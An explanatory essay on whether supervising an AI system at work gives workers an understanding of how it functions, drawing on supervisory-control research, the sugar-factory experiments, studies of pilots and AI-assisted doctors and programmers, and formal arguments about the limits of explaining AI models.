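# Whether supervising an AI system at work gives workers an understanding of how it functions

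## The claim, and what supervision and understanding mean

When a person supervises an artificial intelligence (AI) system at work, the system does a task while the person monitors it and has the power to correct or stop it. Employers and regulators often turn to this arrangement when people worry that machines will make decisions nobody checks. Engineers were already studying it in the 1960s, before modern AI, and named it supervisory control with power stations, aircraft and spacecraft in mind.

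A common criticism of the arrangement is that giving workers the authority to monitor and stop an AI system does not ensure that they know how it functions.

Critics give three reasons why the gap is hard to close: a full explanation of a modern system may be impossible, developers change their systems so often that explanations go out of date, and people cannot keep pace with the machine. The claim is narrower than these reasons may suggest. It is only that the supervisory role does not produce understanding, so some supervisors may still understand their systems very well, perhaps because they helped to build them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) makes a different complaint about human oversight, that simply adding a person to a decision process does not guarantee better outcomes. EDPS attributes many such failures to poor implementation or to a lack of control over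 the system, and a supervisor can lack control while understanding the system perfectly.

### Supervisory control

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 expert workshop, defined supervisory control as what a person does to start, monitor and adjust a process that otherwise runs automatically. In the strict sense, the computer repeatedly reads its sensors, acts and checks the result on its own, while the person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. The broader sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a general command into detailed actions without checking the result.

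The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, the staff work out the details, and the manager gets back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that because the system is complex and acts partly on its own, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in it at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. Supervisors were expected to have only partial knowledge well before machine learning made systems harder to understand.

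Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a warehouse planner oversees a system that assigns customer orders to pickers, who fetch goods from the shelves, and then to packing stations.

- **Planning** is deciding what to hand over to the computer and when to shut it down. Before the shift, the planner decides that the system will allocate everything except bulky furniture, and that orders for the four o'clock lorry come first.
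- **Instructing** is putting the plan into the machine. She enters the priorities and a maximum number of orders per picker.
- **Monitoring** is watching the normal run and making small adjustments. She sees a queue growing in one aisle and lowers the maximum there.
- **Intervening** is breaking into the automatic process. A conveyor jams, so she stops allocation to that part of the building and hands out the orders herself.
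- **Learning** is drawing on experience to plan better. After a few weeks she has noticed that the system overloads the far aisles on Mondays, and she schedules an extra picker.

Monitoring and adjusting alternate within moments, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and learning feeds back into planning only over long intervals. A later version of the list, in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The planner can halt the system because parcels are piling up, but to diagnose the problem she needs to know something about how the system allocates them.

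The other functions may demand little understanding. In the simplest case in Sheridan and Hennessy's report, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. The operator has overridden an automatic system correctly and in time, and need not know anything about the relays behind the panel.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Discussions of AI at work usually sort supervisory roles by the person's part in the decision. Pierre Bérastégui, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, explains in *Artificial intelligence in Industry 4.0* (2024) that a person *in the loop* takes part in every decision cycle, while a person *on the loop* lets the machine complete the process but can step in. The warehouse planner is in the loop if she must approve every batch of orders before it goes out, and on the loop if batches go out automatically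 while she watches a screen with a stop button.

A person *in command* has the wider power to decide whether and how to use the system at all. The planner would have this power if she could stop using the system for the night shift or refuse a new version. In practice, her managers more often have it. European employers' associations and unions endorsed the human-in-command principle in a 2020 agreement on digitalisation, but the principle's content is unsettled. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2023) wrote in a resolution that it "has to be defined".

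None of these labels describes what the person knows. The planner who approves every batch may understand the system less than the one who has only a stop button. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) finds a similar gap in schemes that grade machines by their level of autonomy. These schemes borrow from the OODA loop, a model of decision-making in which a person observes, orients (makes sense of what they observed), decides and acts. In the original model, almost all the complexity is in orienting. The schemes grade deciding and acting, but the failures that critics report are largely failures of orientation.

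### Three kinds of understanding

"Understanding how a system functions" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about supervision comes from running them together.

*Operating knowledge* is knowing what a system can do, where it fails and how to stop or correct it. *Predictive understanding* is being able to say in advance what the system will do with a given input. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowing the internal steps by which the system turns an input into an output.

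The planner could easily have the first without the second. She knows that the system performs badly after a stocktake, when the recorded shelf positions are out of date, and how to switch to manual allocation without losing the orders already in the queue. But she can only guess which picker will get the next order.

Suppose that after some months she notices that orders with frozen goods go to packing station 3, and she now predicts their station correctly nine times out of ten. She has some predictive understanding, but still no mechanistic understanding. All the frozen goods in her warehouse come from one supplier, so she cannot tell whether the system responds to the temperature code or to the supplier's name. This doesn't affect her predictions until a second supplier starts delivering frozen goods and the system sends them to station 5.

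Someone can have the third kind without the other two, either. If the vendor gave the planner the complete file of the system's calculations and taught her to work through it, she could reconstruct how the system allocated one of yesterday's orders. But this would take her days with a calculator, and the next order arrives within seconds. She also would not learn from the file that pressing stop leaves half-filled trolleys in the aisles.

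Predictive understanding is the easiest of the three to test. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that operators often cannot describe their mental models of a system, or describe them and then act otherwise. They suggested asking operators what will happen if they take a given action, and how likely each possible response of the system is. Comparing their answers with what then happens shows how well operators know the system and how well they judge their own knowledge. An operator who makes many confident but wrong predictions needs better training or information.

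### Trained models and opacity

If a programmer had written the planner's system by hand, it might contain a line such as "if the order includes frozen goods, send it to station 3". Someone would have chosen that rule for a reason, and anyone could read it in the code. The developers of a trained model instead collect records of past orders, with the time each one took, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the records. Nobody writes a rule for frozen goods, and if the model has one, it is spread across the weights.

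Training alone does not make a model hard to read. A simple trained model might score each packing station with a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the order (its weight, say, or the number of items) and each w is the importance that training has given to that fact. With five facts, a planner could learn to read it. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review from 2026, counts linear models with few inputs among the interpretable ones, along with decision trees and systems of rules.

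The difficulty begins with neural networks, which stack many such sums in layers and bend the result of each, for instance by replacing every negative total with zero, before passing it on. Because of the bending, a fact that matters a great deal in one order may count for nothing in another, depending on all the other facts. The number of weights also grows quickly. An invented network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 12,100 of them, and it would be a very small one. Bérastégui writes that models of this type cannot be evaluated with a mathematical formula, which is too strong. A network is a formula, and its owner can print out every number in it. It is opaque because no single number stands for anything a person would recognise, and because nobody can follow the whole calculation. (A vendor may keep the numbers secret as well,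 but that is a separate obstacle, and disclosure would remove it.)

### Who makes the claim

Bérastégui makes the case in a chapter of his report entitled "The fallacy of AI transparency". He writes that people can see what goes into an AI system and what comes out, but the steps in between are hard to comprehend, and more accurate models have tended to be less interpretable. Researchers have responded with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its answer. He doubts that these solve the problem, since they are not guaranteed to be correct and the field has no agreed measure of their quality. Even if a model could be fully explained, a person would need a screen through which to monitor it and step in, and designers have found that difficult to provide even for simple systems. AI systems also often make and carry out decisions in microseconds, far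 faster than a person supervising them can act. Finally, workers will in all likelihood lack the time, resources and expertise to use an explanation if they get one.

The last step matters most to the claim about supervision, because better explanation methods would not remove it. It also has the least evidence behind it. Bérastégui's report reviews other people's work on AI and occupational safety, and this chapter cites no study that measured what supervising workers knew about their systems. His remark about time and expertise is a forecast, though a plausible one. The argument from speed holds for a car that brakes before its driver can react, but it is much weaker for a planner who has several minutes before a batch goes out. The chapter barely discusses frequent updates, the second of the critics' three reasons, and mentions AI's rapidly changing character only as a difficulty for the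 law.

His next chapter comes closer to evidence, citing research on pilots who become supervisors of automated aircraft. They gradually lose operational understanding along with their manual flying skills, and so become worse at detecting errors and taking over. That would mean supervision reduces understanding, which is a stronger thesis than the claim needs. But the pilots mostly lose their understanding of flying, and a person can lose that while knowing the autopilot as well as ever.

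A much larger survey gives the claim less support than its size might suggest. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps the published work on a subject without pooling the results. The team searched eight databases for material on AI hazards to workers from 2010 to August 2025, found 25,925 records and kept 216 sources. Schulte had drawn up 14 categories of hazard beforehand, and the team looked for literature supporting each and ended with the same 14. Threats to human agency, autonomy and workers' voice appeared in 93 sources, 33 of them primary research. Schulte and colleagues note that such counts reflect how much people have written about a hazard, not how large or certain it is.

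In their pages on agency, they say that workers' ability to understand and contest an AI system's decisions may affect their relationships and opportunities at work, and that workers lose agency when a system gives no sign that it is failing. The remedy they report for the second problem is to build in failure indicators, which would teach workers more about operating the system but not about how it works. They do not directly say that supervising a system fails to teach people how it works. Elsewhere they write that operators must be able to analyse and understand AI-driven machines easily, but they cite Bérastégui for this, so the two works are not independent evidence on this point. Fewer than half of the sources proposed a way to control a hazard, and hardly any had tested one.

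### The case that supervisors need less

Many people who work on human oversight would accept that authority and understanding differ, and wouldn't see this as a great problem. They would say that a supervisor needs only enough understanding to do the job, and that an employer can teach that much.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 paper that applies lessons from aviation to medicine, argues that clinicians need an operational understanding of how an AI system behaves in practice, including which factors contributed to a risk score, so that they can tell when to rely on it and when to disengage. The average clinician does not need to know the inner workings of a neural network. More detail can make things worse, because an elaborate explanation may lead clinicians to trust the system more than they should. The paper's model is a rule that pilots should understand what the automation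 is doing at all times and, when they no longer do, return to safety by reducing the level of automation step by step.

People in healthcare interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* also treated supervision as a separate skill. One distinguished "how to use a device versus how to supervise a system". Another thought that training in how to read an AI should be as basic as training in how to read an X-ray. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy held that an operator with an appropriate mental model can handle even a complex system, and that training and design should aim to instil that model. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires an effective overseer to have, among other things, "suitable" access to the relevant facts about the situation, which is much less than complete knowledge of the system. Similarly, a draft of the European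 Union's AI Act required overseers to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*.

None of this contradicts the claim as stated. If supervisors need training, the role alone has not given them the understanding. The disagreement is over how much the missing understanding matters. Bérastégui assumes that full human command requires more interpretability than the technology yet offers. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls oversight superficial where explanations are inadequate, because people cannot meaningfully evaluate outputs they do not understand.

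That seems wrong as a general rule. The planner can see that sixty orders an hour are too many for one picker without knowing how the system arrived at sixty. She is in a weaker position when the second supplier's frozen food goes to station 5. If station 5 has no freezer and the packers complain within the hour, operating knowledge is enough for her to stop the system, send the orders to station 3 by hand and report the fault. If the food thaws slightly and customers only notice days later, she could have stopped the system throughout that time but had no reason to.

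## What people learn about a system by supervising it

Sheridan counted learning among the supervisor's functions, and a planner who watches and corrects her allocation system for a year could plausibly come to understand it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea since the 1970s, using small simulated systems whose rules they had written themselves. *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving* (Buchner, 1995) describes an early example by the British psychologist Donald Broadbent, in which participants managed a city's traffic by setting parking fees and the interval between buses. They learned to control the system reasonably well but were strikingly bad at answering questions about it.

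### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, looked more closely at this gap, partly with a simulated sugar factory that many other researchers went on to use. The participant decides how many workers to hire, sees how much sugar the factory makes, and decides again. The aim is to keep output at 9,000 tons. The program follows a rule that participants never see:

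Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Pₜ is the new output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the new workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous output. Output and workforce both run from 1 to 12, and the program replaces any result outside that range with the nearest limit.

Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the participant hires 800 workers. Output rises to 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. That is close to the target, so she keeps 800 workers, but output falls to 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, or 6,000 tons, because a high output on one turn lowers output on the next. On about two turns in three, the program also adds or subtracts 1,000 tons at random, which makes the pattern harder to spot.

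Practice made participants significantly better at controlling such systems, but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction helped participants answer more questions correctly, but it didn't improve their control unless they also had to talk through the task as they did it.

People who controlled the system well tended to give worse answers to questions about it. Of ten correlations between control and correct answers, nine were negative, and the average was −0.31, though only one of the nine was statistically significant on its own. Broadbent and his colleagues suggested that people learn in two ways. They learn some things deliberately and can easily report them, but they also passively build up experience that they cannot put into words. If so, a supervisor could become very good at her job without learning anything she could explain to a colleague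 or an accident investigator.

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. (Berry had run the original experiments.) They wrote the factory out as a table, with a row for each possible previous output, a column for each possible workforce, and the next output in each of the 144 cells. A typical test question gave participants an output of 6,000 tons and a new workforce of 900 and asked what would happen next, which amounted to asking about one cell. People who control the factory well keep returning to the target and see the same few cells, while people who control it badly see more of the table and can later answer questions about more of it.

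To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answer twelve questions. In the second block, students who met more cells spent fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students correctly answered 56% of the questions about cells they had met and 39% of those about cells they had not.

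The direct correlation between control and answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. A statistical procedure then separated out ten students who had either learned almost nothing or mastered both control and the questions. Among the remaining 28, the correlation was −0.73, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the procedure had sorted the students by the same two scores. The procedure did not use the number of cells they had met, and among these 28, students who had met more cells tended to spend fewer turns on target (−0.67) and give better answers (0.64).

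Wide experience was not enough by itself either. In a second experiment, one group of students had a new production target in every block, while the other kept the same target throughout. The first group met more cells (about 40 against 31) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24 against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that these students met too many cells too briefly to remember them. The students did learn that the largest possible workforce always gives the largest possible output and the smallest gives the smallest, and they could apply this rule to cells they had never seen.

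People who control a system can learn facts about it that they can put into words, but mostly about the cases they have met often. A planner who keeps her warehouse running smoothly will know the ordinary weekday well. She has never had to deal with the second supplier's frozen goods, and the better she does her job, the less often she will meet unusual cases like that.

People can also control the factory fairly well without knowing anything about it. Five of the 38 students said that it was important to keep about 900 workers for an output of 9,000 tons. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 participants who kept 900 workers on every turn, and they were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. The real students averaged 7.6 in the first block and 9.1 in the second. The strategy works because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, so the factory stays at 9,000 tons until a random change disturbs it. But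 the students may only have noticed that both numbers began with a nine. An employer who judged these participants' understanding by their results would credit them with knowledge they did not need to achieve those results.

Some ways of working on the task seem to teach more. In two experiments with a similar task, McGeorge and Burton (*The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*) found that participants who explained their reasoning aloud controlled the system better. Berry and Broadbent had not found this benefit from merely talking aloud. Graphs of the system's behaviour also helped.

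Prior knowledge can make it harder to learn how a system works. Buchner reports an experiment in which participants controlled a system described in two ways, as an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges and as a cherry tree whose water, light and warmth affected its cherries, leaves and insects. The same equations governed both. Participants learned a good deal about the machine and nothing about the tree, presumably because they already had ideas about trees and stuck to them. The planner has the same difficulty when she sees frozen goods go to station 3. She knows why she would send them there and can easily assume that the system does so for the same reason.

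These tasks are small, and most participants were students who had spent about an hour on them. Sheridan and Hennessy had warned that simplified laboratory tasks may leave out critical conditions, and considered experienced participants essential for research on supervision. The sugar factory task also gives participants more opportunity to learn than a supervisor may have, because they make every decision and see the result at once. A person who oversees an automatic system may watch for hours and decide very little.

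### Monitoring compared with manual control

*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) compared people who steered a moving display by hand with people who watched an autopilot steer it. From time to time the system's response to the controls changed, and both groups had to report this as a failure. Those who steered detected the failures better.

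That could be because they felt the change through the control stick. To test this, Kessel and Wickens moved participants from one role to the other. People who had first practised steering were better at detecting failures as monitors than people who had practised only monitoring, even though neither group now had a stick. Practising monitoring first did not similarly help people who went on to steer. Steering had evidently taught participants something about the system's normal behaviour that watching had not.

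Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, varied the amount of automation in a car-navigation task. The levels ranged from participants making the decisions alone to a computer making and carrying them out. At the levels in between, the computer only advised, needed the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. The computer then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. After full automation, they were slower to decide and had lower situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They could still report the basic facts of the situation but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant. The intermediate levels did less harm, so it matters a good deal whether a person takes part in decisions or only monitors them, at least for this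 kind of knowledge.

Both experiments measured what people knew about the process the machine was controlling, not whether they understood how the autopilot or the navigation program worked. Understanding the process is still very relevant to supervision, since a person who can't tell what a situation means will struggle to see that the machine has misread it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft that is still cited in discussions of AI. She argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations that nobody foresaw. The operator must therefore watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

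Taking over from an automated system requires both manual skill and knowledge of the process. Bainbridge held that physical skills decline without use, and that knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute, because people won't understand much of it or remember it when they need it. But automation takes away the practice, and the more reliable it is, the less practice the operator gets. An experienced operator who becomes a monitor may in time become inexperienced, and when they have to take over, the plant is probably already in an unusual state.

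She added that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If employers introduced the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how the same people could judge whether its decisions are right.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own, and she showed only that supervision removes one way of learning, through practice. A supervisor might still learn by predicting each of the machine's decisions and checking her predictions, or by taking over regularly when nothing is wrong. But the supervisory role doesn't automatically include these activities, so an employer has to arrange them.

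Reliability also limits what a supervisor can learn from the machine's mistakes. Suppose the planner's system sends out 400 batches a week. If one batch in twenty contains a mistake, she has 20 examples a week of where it fails. If the vendor improves the system so that only one in a thousand does, she gets fewer than two a month, and two mistakes may have nothing in common. She may also miss them. In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people check a machine less when it has been reliable, especially when they have other work to do, and that both experts and novices do this.

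### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Airline pilots are a demanding test of the claim that supervising a system teaches people how it works, because they have long training, regular checks and daily experience with the systems they supervise. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots who used flight-management computers. These computers can fly much of the route by themselves, switching between modes that determine, for example, whether they hold an altitude or a rate of descent. They sometimes switch modes without a command from the pilot.

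In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (1992), Sarter and Woods collected pilots' accounts and observed crews learning to fly an automated aircraft. Pilots became competent in standard operations, but they had gaps in their knowledge of how the computer's functions fitted together, and in some situations they had trouble following what it was doing. The automation sometimes surprised them even after long use.

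Such accounts could exaggerate the problem, since people remember surprises. In a follow-up published in 1994, Sarter and Woods therefore gave 20 experienced airline pilots simulator tasks chosen to reveal what they knew. Most handled the routine tasks without much difficulty, and the problems appeared in unusual situations with little time to think. For instance, many did not know that the automatic throttle could still be active after an aborted take-off at low speed, and might push the levers forward again if they only pulled them back. Some pilots also did not realize they had such gaps in their knowledge.

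The pattern is similar to that of the sugar factory. Pilots knew the parts of the system they had encountered on ordinary flights, but they knew much less about the rest. Engineers had written the rules of these computers by hand, so somebody at the manufacturer could have explained every mode change. Experienced supervisors can therefore misunderstand a system even if it is not an opaque neural network, and making AI models easier to interpret would not by itself fill this kind of gap in their knowledge.

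Experience had still taught the pilots to operate the system and, usually, to predict what it would do. Sarter and Woods's results suggest that supervision doesn't produce complete operating knowledge, but they give no reason to think that it produces none.

### When workers hand tasks to AI

Research on AI at work began with a concern about job control, the influence that workers have over how and when they do their tasks. Psychologists have linked low job control to poorer motivation, satisfaction and health. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) discusses job control and examines a large German survey of machines and software that give instructions to workers, including systems that don't use AI. It found that a substantial part of the automation was in decision-making, while people still did the physical work.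 This is nearly the reverse of supervisory control, and workers get practice in the physical work, from which they learn the least about how the system decides.

The survey measured autonomy and well-being, but one of the older theories in the paper also bears on understanding. Robert Karasek developed it in the 1970s, sorting jobs by how demanding they are and how much freedom workers have to make decisions. He expected people in "quiet" jobs, with wide freedom and few demands, to add little to their competence. A supervisor who has full authority over a system but rarely has to intervene is in such a job.

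More recent studies have tested what happens to people's knowledge when AI does part of their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers. All of them worked with a programming library that was new to them, and about half could use an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

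Participants' scores seem to have depended on how they used the assistant. Those who gave it the whole task, or came to rely on it as they went along, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, or asked it to explain the code it had produced, averaged 65% or more. These subgroups were very small, and participants chose how to work, so the better scorers may have been more interested in the subject to begin with. The trial also covered only one short session. It is strong evidence that people can finish a task with AI and learn less about the task, but much weaker evidence about which habits would prevent this.

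A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, examined doctors who already had the skill of finding polyps. Four endoscopy centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The team compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

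All 19 doctors were highly experienced, which makes a fall of six percentage points within months surprising. It may not be entirely due to AI. The team did not assign doctors or patients at random, and may not have fully corrected for differences between the two groups of patients or in the doctors' workload. If the effect is real, it fits Bainbridge's expectation that skill declines without use, although these doctors still held the instrument and watched the screen, and had handed over only part of the looking to the AI.

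Neither study tested whether people understood the AI. The programmers answered questions about a code library, and the doctors looked for polyps. The results are therefore not evidence that using AI makes people understand it less, and both groups may have learned something about when their assistant was reliable. But a poor understanding of the work itself can indirectly weaken supervision. A programmer who does not understand the code can't tell good output from bad, and in most jobs checking the output is the only way a worker can find out where the system fails.

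### Whether good control requires a model

A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, appears to contradict much of this. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If they are right, a supervisor who controls an AI system well must have a model of it, which might suggest that the supervisor understands it.

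The theorem concerns a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to each state with an action. State and action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation good when it keeps the outcome as constant as possible, which they measure by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied.

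For example, suppose a simplified sugar factory has no random changes, and each morning the previous day's output is equally likely to have been 5, 7, 9 or 11 thousand tons. A manager who always hires 900 workers gets 12, 11, 9 or 7 thousand tons, respectively (the first would be 13, but the factory's limit is 12). These four outcomes are equally likely, so the entropy of the output is 2 bits. A manager who matches the four previous outputs with 700, 800, 900 or 1,000 workers, respectively, always gets 9,000 tons, so the entropy is zero.

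The proof considers a regulator that sometimes produces one outcome from a given state and sometimes another. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be less varied and their entropy lower. An optimal regulator therefore always produces the same outcome from a given state. If it uses two actions that lead to that outcome, it can drop one without changing the outcome. The simplest optimal regulator thus has a single fixed action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this assignment of actions to states a model of the system.

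This is a very minimal kind of model. The second manager has one if she keeps a four-line card on her desk, even if she doesn't know the equation and can't explain why the card works. Even less than that can count as a model. A manager who hires 100 workers every morning always gets 1,000 tons, the lowest possible output, so the entropy of her output is zero. By the theorem's measure she is a perfect regulator, though her "model" treats all states alike. A supervisor who presses the stop button as soon as the system starts would be in the same position.

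The objection still has some force when the goal is useful. To get 9,000 tons every morning, the manager must respond differently to different states, so she must at least be able to tell them apart. Similarly, a planner who reliably corrects the right batches has learned to distinguish them from the others. This ability is real operating knowledge. But the theorem describes the best possible regulators, and the students in the sugar-factory experiments were on target less than a third of the time. In the warehouse, the allocation system also regulates the flow of orders, while the planner steps in only occasionally, so if anything has to be a model of the warehouse, it is the system.

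Even a perfect regulator would not need to know how the machine works inside. A programmer could build the sugar factory with either the equation or the table of 144 cells, and add the same random changes to both versions. The two programs would respond identically to every decision. Someone who had run the factory for years, and could predict it as well as anyone can, would have no way to tell which version it was.

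## Why a complete explanation may be impossible

People who supervise a system often don't learn how it works by watching it, but someone else could tell them. Whoever wrote the two versions of the sugar factory could show the manager the code and settle in a minute what years of practice could not. Critics of human oversight doubt that anyone could do the same for a modern AI system, because a complete explanation may be more than a person can understand. If they are right, training and documentation can give supervisors only a partial understanding of the system.

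### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. Its owner may keep it secret. The people who deal with it may lack the technical skills to read it. Or the system may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

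Secrecy is the main obstacle to explaining COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand. Judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if the company disclosed it.

In an overview of AI risks at work, the CDC, the US public health agency, says that employers, workers and safety specialists would need new computer science skills to check for themselves that a system is safe. The agency expects many of them to find this a heavy burden. Still, an employer can address both obstacles by requiring the vendor to disclose the model under the contract, and by training people or hiring an expert.

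Neither measure makes the system smaller. Suppose the warehouse planner has a degree in machine learning and her vendor gives her the 12,100 weights of the invented network described earlier. At one weight per second, she could read them all in under three and a half hours, and she still wouldn't know where the frozen goods go. A language model with 100 billion weights would take her more than 3,000 years. Only scale could make a complete explanation impossible in principle, but the three obstacles are easy to confuse. A vendor who calls its system a "black box" may mean that nobody can understand it or only that the company doesn't want to show it.

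### The compression argument

Rudin argues that explanations of a model "must be wrong." If an explanation agreed with the model in every respect, it would be the model, and its users would not need the original.

1. A complete explanation lets a reader work out what the model will do with any input. If it leaves even one output open, something is missing.
2. An explanation that does this could replace the model, so it is a full description of the model's behaviour.
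3. Every model has a shortest full description, and no complete explanation can be shorter.
4. People can read and remember only so much. If the shortest full description exceeds that limit, every explanation they can take in is wrong or incomplete for at least one input.

The sugar factory shows that something large can have a short complete explanation. Few people could memorise its table of 144 cells, but one short equation and two limits can replace it if the random changes are ignored.

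If someone fills in the 144 cells by drawing a number from 1 to 12 at random for each, there are 12¹⁴⁴ possible tables, and specifying one takes about 516 bits (zeros and ones). There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 500 bits, so fewer than one table in 77,000 can have one. For almost all of these tables, then, an explanation can be at most about 3% shorter than the table itself.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses this kind of counting to make a stronger claim. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and he argues that some decisions of superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human abilities, will always be unexplainable. An explanation has to give all the relevant information in a shorter form than the whole model, so it is a kind of lossless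 compression, and some data cannot be compressed without loss.

The counting argument shows that most tables are incompressible, but not that a trained model resembles them. A model can learn from records of past orders only because the records contain patterns, and patterns make short descriptions possible. A trained model is probably less compressible than the equation but more compressible than the random table, and the counting argument does not show by how much. Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable.

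Rao (2025) proves a formal version of this argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, and measures the complexity of each by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise g and f would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. That program would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

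The theorem is correct but weaker than it may sound. The explanation has to be wrong for at least one input, but that input may never occur. A one-page summary of the planner's system that failed only for orders containing both a sofa and frozen peas would still be excellent. The theorem also depends on how complex the model is, and Rao proves that a model of low complexity has a perfect explanation of equally low complexity. File size doesn't settle which case applies. The planner's network has 12,100 weights, but it may only send frozen goods to station 3 and everything else to the nearest station, and that rule would then explain its behaviour completely. No general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can find out how complex a network is just by measuring it.

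The length of a description also does not determine how easy it is to understand. A five-line program can baffle an expert, while a long manual may be usable if the reader needs only one page at a time. Rudin mentions logical models that are large overall but use only a small part to explain any one decision. The argument from human memory is much less convincing for such models, because nobody has to keep the whole model in mind at once.

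### Whether good performance requires complexity

Applying the compression argument to real systems requires some reason to believe they are too complex to describe briefly. Suzuki and Wang (2026) try to give one in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They argue that four things cannot all be true: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour. Because interpretability is hard to define, they replace it with shortness, which is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

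Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, their main result is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[C(Y|X)].

X is an input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over the cases the system meets. Q(Y|X) is the probability the AI assigns to the correct output, so the first term is small if the AI performs well. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, and its average represents the complexity of the environment.

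The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets a reader calculate the AI's probabilities. Given these probabilities, a standard coding method can specify the correct output in about −log Q(Y|X) further bits. The explanation and the code together describe the output, so their combined length cannot be less than that of its shortest description. Any completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs well in a sufficiently complex environment must therefore be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

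That is probably good advice, but the inequality supports it only weakly for many systems that people supervise at work. An output can be described by writing it out, so C(Y|X) can never be much greater than the length of the output. If the planner's system chooses among eight packing stations, three bits are enough to name one, and the theorem requires almost nothing of the explanation. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "this order certainly goes to station 3" is a completely faithful explanation of what a deterministic system does with that order, even though it is useless to a planner who wants to know why.

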